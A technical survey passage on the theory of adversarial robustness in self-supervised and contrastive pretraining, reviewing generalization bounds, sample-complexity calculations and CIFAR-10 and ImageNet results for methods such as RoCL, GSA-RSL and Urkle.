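A direct calculation shows why robustness requires extra examples. Let every coordinate of μ be 1, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 100. The simplest classifier flips the sign of the negative examples, averages all *n* examples and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is then 1 plus noise of size 100/√*n*. Through each coordinate, an attacker can shift the classifier's score by ε times the size of the weight, including the part that is only noise.

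| Labeled examples | Noise in each weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 2 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The extra examples don't need labels. In self-training, the classifier built from 100 labeled examples assigns pseudo-labels to the rest, and 84% of these are correct. The 16% that are wrong cancel part of the signal and leave 68% of it, so matching the labeled examples takes about 1/0.68² ≈ 2.2 times as many unlabeled ones. The proved guarantee is much looser, with a constant of 4 for labeled examples and 288 for unlabeled ones. It requires 720,000 unlabeled examples, while this calculation suggests about 22,000.

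The proven lower bound on the data needed for robust learning is also loose. It equals the formula divided by 8 log *d*, or about 23 examples in this case, which is fewer than the 100 used for ordinary learning. With *n*₀ and ε unchanged, *d* must exceed roughly 30 million before the theorem shows that robust learning needs more data.

Uesato and colleagues proved that even a single labeled example can be enough in this model. The proof in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses unlabeled examples to locate the line through the two cluster centres, and the labeled one to determine which end is positive. Real unlabeled collections also contain irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues show that if only half of the unlabeled data belongs to the two clusters, self-training needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many unlabeled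 examples in total.

Their experiments with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, still support the main idea. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels added at most one more point. But self-training starts with labels for the target task, whereas a general-purpose encoder has to become robust before anyone has chosen a task.

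### Zou and Liu's bound

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, connect the contrastive loss under attack to the robustness of later classifiers. They assume that every image belongs to a latent class and that later tasks use the same classes. A positive pair is two images drawn independently from one class, and each negative comes from a class drawn independently at random. The later classifier is a mean classifier, which compares an image's features with the average clean features of each class.

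With one negative per anchor, the adversarial contrastive risk is

$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{con}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big]$$

where ℓ is a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, that is low when the anchor resembles its positive more than its negative. Let *f̂* be the encoder with the lowest such loss on *M* training triples, each made up of an anchor, a positive and a negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder *f* in the family under consideration satisfies

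$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{sup}}(\hat f)\le\frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big[\tilde L_{\mathrm{con}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)+O\Big(\mathfrak{R}+B\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\Big)\Big]$$

The left side is the robust classification loss averaged over random two-class tasks. On the right, τ is the probability that a negative shares the anchor's class, and *B* is the largest value the loss can take. The complexity term ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the family:

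$$\mathfrak{R}=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{f}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i\,g_f(z_i)\Big]$$

Here *g_f*(*zᵢ*) is the worst-case loss of encoder *f* on triple *i*, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is high if, for almost any choice of signs, some encoder in the family has high losses where σᵢ is +1 and low losses where it is −1. Such a family can fit chance patterns in the training data, so a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on new images. The complexity is zero for a family with only one encoder, because the random signs average out.

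The proof has four main steps:

1. Replace the features of the positive and the negative with the averages for their classes. Because ℓ is convex, this can only lower the expected loss.
2. Separate the cases in which the anchor and negative share a class. Their class averages are then identical and cancel, which leaves a loss of exactly ℓ(0).
3. In the remaining cases, the loss is exactly the robust loss of the mean classifier. Solving for it gives the factor 1/(1 − τ). The best linear classifier can't do worse than the mean classifier.
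4. Use Rademacher complexity to account for the difference between the training triples and new data.

### False negatives and realistic sizes

The bound accounts for false negatives through τ, which is 0.1 for ten equally common classes. It subtracts τℓ(0), the smallest loss that false negatives can cause on average, but any further loss from them remains. For instance, an attack that moves the features of one cat image towards those of another raises the contrastive loss without causing a classification error, which loosens the bound. The bound also loosens when features are spread widely within a class, as Gupta and colleagues argued they are after contrastive training.

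With *k* negatives, the relevant probability is that at least one is false, which is 1 − 0.9ᵏ for ten equal classes. The factor in front of the bound becomes 1/0.9ᵏ, which is 1.1 for one negative, 2.9 for ten and about 38,000 for a hundred. For the 1,022 negatives in an ACL batch it is about 6 × 10⁴⁶, which makes the bound useless.

That growth comes from the proof technique and does not mean that using many negatives is harmful. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves bounds for ordinary contrastive learning that become tight as the number of negatives grows, even when some are false negatives. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 bound by Ghanooni and colleagues for the adversarial case, which depends only logarithmically on the number of negatives.

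The complexity term is too large even with one negative. For fully connected networks, Zou and Liu's estimate is proportional to

$$S\sqrt{\frac{\text{layers}\times\text{weights}}{M}}$$

where *S* limits how much the loss can vary. Ignoring constants, the bound therefore excludes nothing unless *M* exceeds the number of layers times the number of weights. A tiny network that maps a CIFAR-10 image to 100 hidden units and then to 100 features has 317,200 weights in two layers, so it would need more than 634,000 independent triples. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 provide about 16,700. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights and many more layers, although the theorem doesn't cover its design.

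The assumption about positive pairs is a more basic problem. Label-free methods pair two views of the same photograph, because finding a second, independent photograph of a dog requires knowing which photographs show dogs. One proposed way to close this gap is augmentation overlap, the idea that strong crops of different dogs can look alike. The assumption that later tasks use the same classes can also fail. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) drops this assumption for ordinary contrastive learning, but its bound adds a bias term for the mismatch between pretraining and the later task.

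Based on their theory, Zou and Liu recommend penalizing large weights, which reduces the complexity term, and comparing each anchor with the average of several positives and several negatives, which tightens the bound. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with a network of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Under PGD at a radius of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), a small weight penalty raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.3%, while the largest penalty had no effect. Averaging over larger groups also improved accuracy under attack. These gains are in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiments are too small to show that the bound explains the robustness of ACL or RoCL.

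### Adding a clean loss and a global comparison

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, arrive at a different training loss. Their first bound has the form

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}\le\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{clean}}+A}\,\big(1+\sqrt{D}\big)$$

where *L*_clean is the contrastive loss on unperturbed images and *A* depends on the number and weight of the negatives. *D* is the largest difference an attacker can create between the overall distributions of clean and perturbed features. A second bound uses the contrastive loss on perturbed images plus a similar measure of difference.

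Matching the overall distributions of clean and perturbed features is not enough to guarantee robustness. Suppose an encoder separates cats and dogs perfectly, both are equally common, and an attack gives every cat the features of a dog and vice versa. The overall distribution of features stays the same, but every prediction is wrong. An early step in the proof uses only the difference between the distributions under the actual attack, which is zero here, and would wrongly imply a low robust loss. The step needs the assumption that perturbed features belong to the same class as the clean features they resemble. The adversarial contrastive loss in the second bound would be high in this example, so there is good reason to keep it in training.

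The recommended method, GSA-RSL, combines contrastive losses on clean and perturbed images. It applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to the clean loss, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It also trains a discriminator, a small network that tries to tell clean features from perturbed ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with standard linear probing:

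| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.4% | 38.5% |
| Clean and adversarial losses | 84.4% | 40.9% |
| With SAM | 84.7% | 41.0% |
| With discriminator | 84.4% | 41.5% |
| With both (GSA-RSL) | 85.1% | 41.7% |

SAM and the discriminator together added less than a point of accuracy under attack, and most of the improvement over RoCL was present without them. Tran and colleagues also found that giving the clean loss more weight improved both standard and robust accuracy. The experiments therefore support their advice to include a clean contrastive loss, as ACL already does, more clearly than they support adding SAM or the discriminator.

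Under AutoAttack, GSA-RSL reached 38.6% accuracy and RoCL 34.2%. Adding the new components to DynACL raised its accuracy from 42.1% to 43.3%. Luo and colleagues' results for RoCL and DynACL differ from these baselines by about 8 and 3 points, respectively, so DynACL's gain of about one point is hard to interpret.

### Bounds that depend only on feature movement

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, avoid assumptions about latent classes and negatives altogether (they are not the team behind CARE). Their encoder gives each image a probability distribution *p*(*z* | *x*) over features instead of a single vector. If the loss of the later classifier never exceeds *C*, then for any task on the same images

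$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}\le L_{\mathrm{clean}}+\frac{C}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x')\big)}$$

Here *L*_clean is the classification loss on unperturbed images. The square-root term contains no labels, so a developer can reduce it before knowing the task. The reasoning is that a bounded loss can't change much if the distribution of features hardly changes. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the KL divergence to ordinary distance because an encoder can reduce distances by scaling down all its features, and the later classifier can undo this with larger weights.

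The condition for a useful guarantee is strict. Suppose *C* = 3 and the features follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation *s* in every direction. If an attack moves the centre of the distribution by a distance *r*, the square-root term contributes 1.5*r*/*s*. To guarantee that the loss rises by no more than 0.5, the encoder must limit the shift to a third of *s*. Adding a lot of noise to the features would increase *s* and allow a larger shift, but the classes would then overlap and the clean loss would rise.

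Their method, Urkle, adds the KL term to SimCLR and treats the perturbed images as extra positives. On CIFAR-10 it reached 42.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 40.3% for RoCL, but clean accuracy fell from 83.7% to 82.3%. With 1,000 labels for the linear classifier, robust accuracy was 37.6% for Urkle and 34.4% for RoCL. On ImageNet at 2/255, it was 25.7% for Urkle and 23.2% for RoCL.

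These gains are in the direction the theory predicts, but the extra positives may account for part of them. Urkle was also trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, twice as long as the original RoCL. Its features are random at test time, which can make gradients less reliable, and the main results don't include AutoAttack.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a similar result for ordinary encoders with fixed feature vectors. For cross-entropy, the average increase in loss under attack is at most

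$$2\,\max_i\|w_i\|\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x_j+\delta)-f(x_j)\|$$

where *wᵢ* is the linear classifier's weight vector for class *i*. Multiplying by the weights accounts for the shrinking problem, since smaller features usually need larger weights.

They checked this bound on encoders from supervised adversarial training. For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, an attack increased the loss by 0.74, while the bound allowed an increase of about 8.6. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the bound was too loose to predict useful robustness. Across the six combinations of pretraining and test data, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the actual increase. Penalizing large classifier weights reduced the actual increase from 0.74 to 0.46, as the formula suggests.

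### A possible mechanism

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, propose that adversarial pretraining makes each hidden unit respond to only one or a few features. They call this feature purification and analyse it in two-layer networks. In their model, each image contains a few active features out of many, such as 10 out of 1,000.

A hidden unit that responds to several features switches on when any of them is active, which lets an attacker use the inactive ones too. If all features matter equally, the effect of an ℓ2 attack grows with the square root of the number of features it can reach. With 10 of 1,000 features active, this is √10 ≈ 3.2 when each unit responds to one feature, but up to √1,000 ≈ 31.6 when units mix them. Networks with or without mixing can have nearly the lowest possible clean loss, but only those with almost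 no mixing also come close to the lowest adversarial loss. A linear classifier trained on top of these networks with clean images is then also robust.

In the contrastive version, negatives cause the purification. The loss multiplies the features of two images. If an attack changes a feature that is inactive in both views of one image, the change is multiplied by zero and disappears. In a pair of different images, that feature may be active in the other image, so the change alters the loss. This explanation doesn't fit well with DeACL, where adding negatives reduced robust accuracy, or with BYORL, which doesn't use negatives.

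Xing and colleagues tested inheritance with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a linear classifier trained on clean images, accuracy under PGD was 39.3% after RoCL pretraining and 42.9% after supervised adversarial pretraining. Training the classifier on perturbed images raised these figures to 46.2% and 48.4%. Their pictures of the first layer show fewer colours in each filter after adversarial training, which is consistent with purification. But the accuracy results don't distinguish purification from other explanations, and PGD overstates RoCL's robustness.

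### Transformers that adapt from examples

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) shows that adversarial pretraining can be optimal for tasks not seen in training, though in a much simpler setting than image encoders. It studies in-context learning, in which a transformer receives labeled examples in its input and classifies a new one without changing its weights. Every task uses the same two Gaussian clusters, with means ±μ and covariance Σ, randomly rotated. The transformer has to infer the rotation from *N* clean examples and then classify a perturbed one.

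The best possible ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, before rotation. Against ℓ2 attacks, the best weights are (Σ + τ*I*)⁻¹μ, where τ (unrelated to the false-negative probability above) grows with the attack radius. Suppose one feature has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, and another has mean 1 and variance 1. The first is weak but very consistent. With an attack radius of 0.54, for which τ is 1, the two classifiers compare as follows:

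| Classifier | Weight on weak feature | Weight on strong feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 20 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best under attack | 0.20 | 0.50 | 86% | 69% |

The ordinary classifier relies on a feature that the attacker can easily reverse. Ordinary pretraining teaches a transformer to imitate this classifier, so its robust error stays a fixed amount above the minimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial pretraining on *T* tasks brings the robust error towards the minimum, with an excess of order

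$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

This holds if the transformer has at least *r* layers, where *r* is the number of different noise levels among the directions that separate the clusters. When *r* = 1, as when all features have equal variance, the ordinary and robust weights point in the same direction, and ordinary pretraining is optimal too. Robust prediction also needs more examples. It needs a number proportional to √*d* to come within a fixed distance of its minimum error, while ordinary prediction needs only one to come within the same distance of its own.

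The theorem covers linear attention, a simplified form of transformer attention, and assumes that all tasks share the same mean and covariance before rotation. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention on two-class image tasks with unseen classes. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Both the pretraining tasks and the examples in the input have labels, so the results are evidence that robustness can transfer to new tasks, but not that it can be learned without labels.
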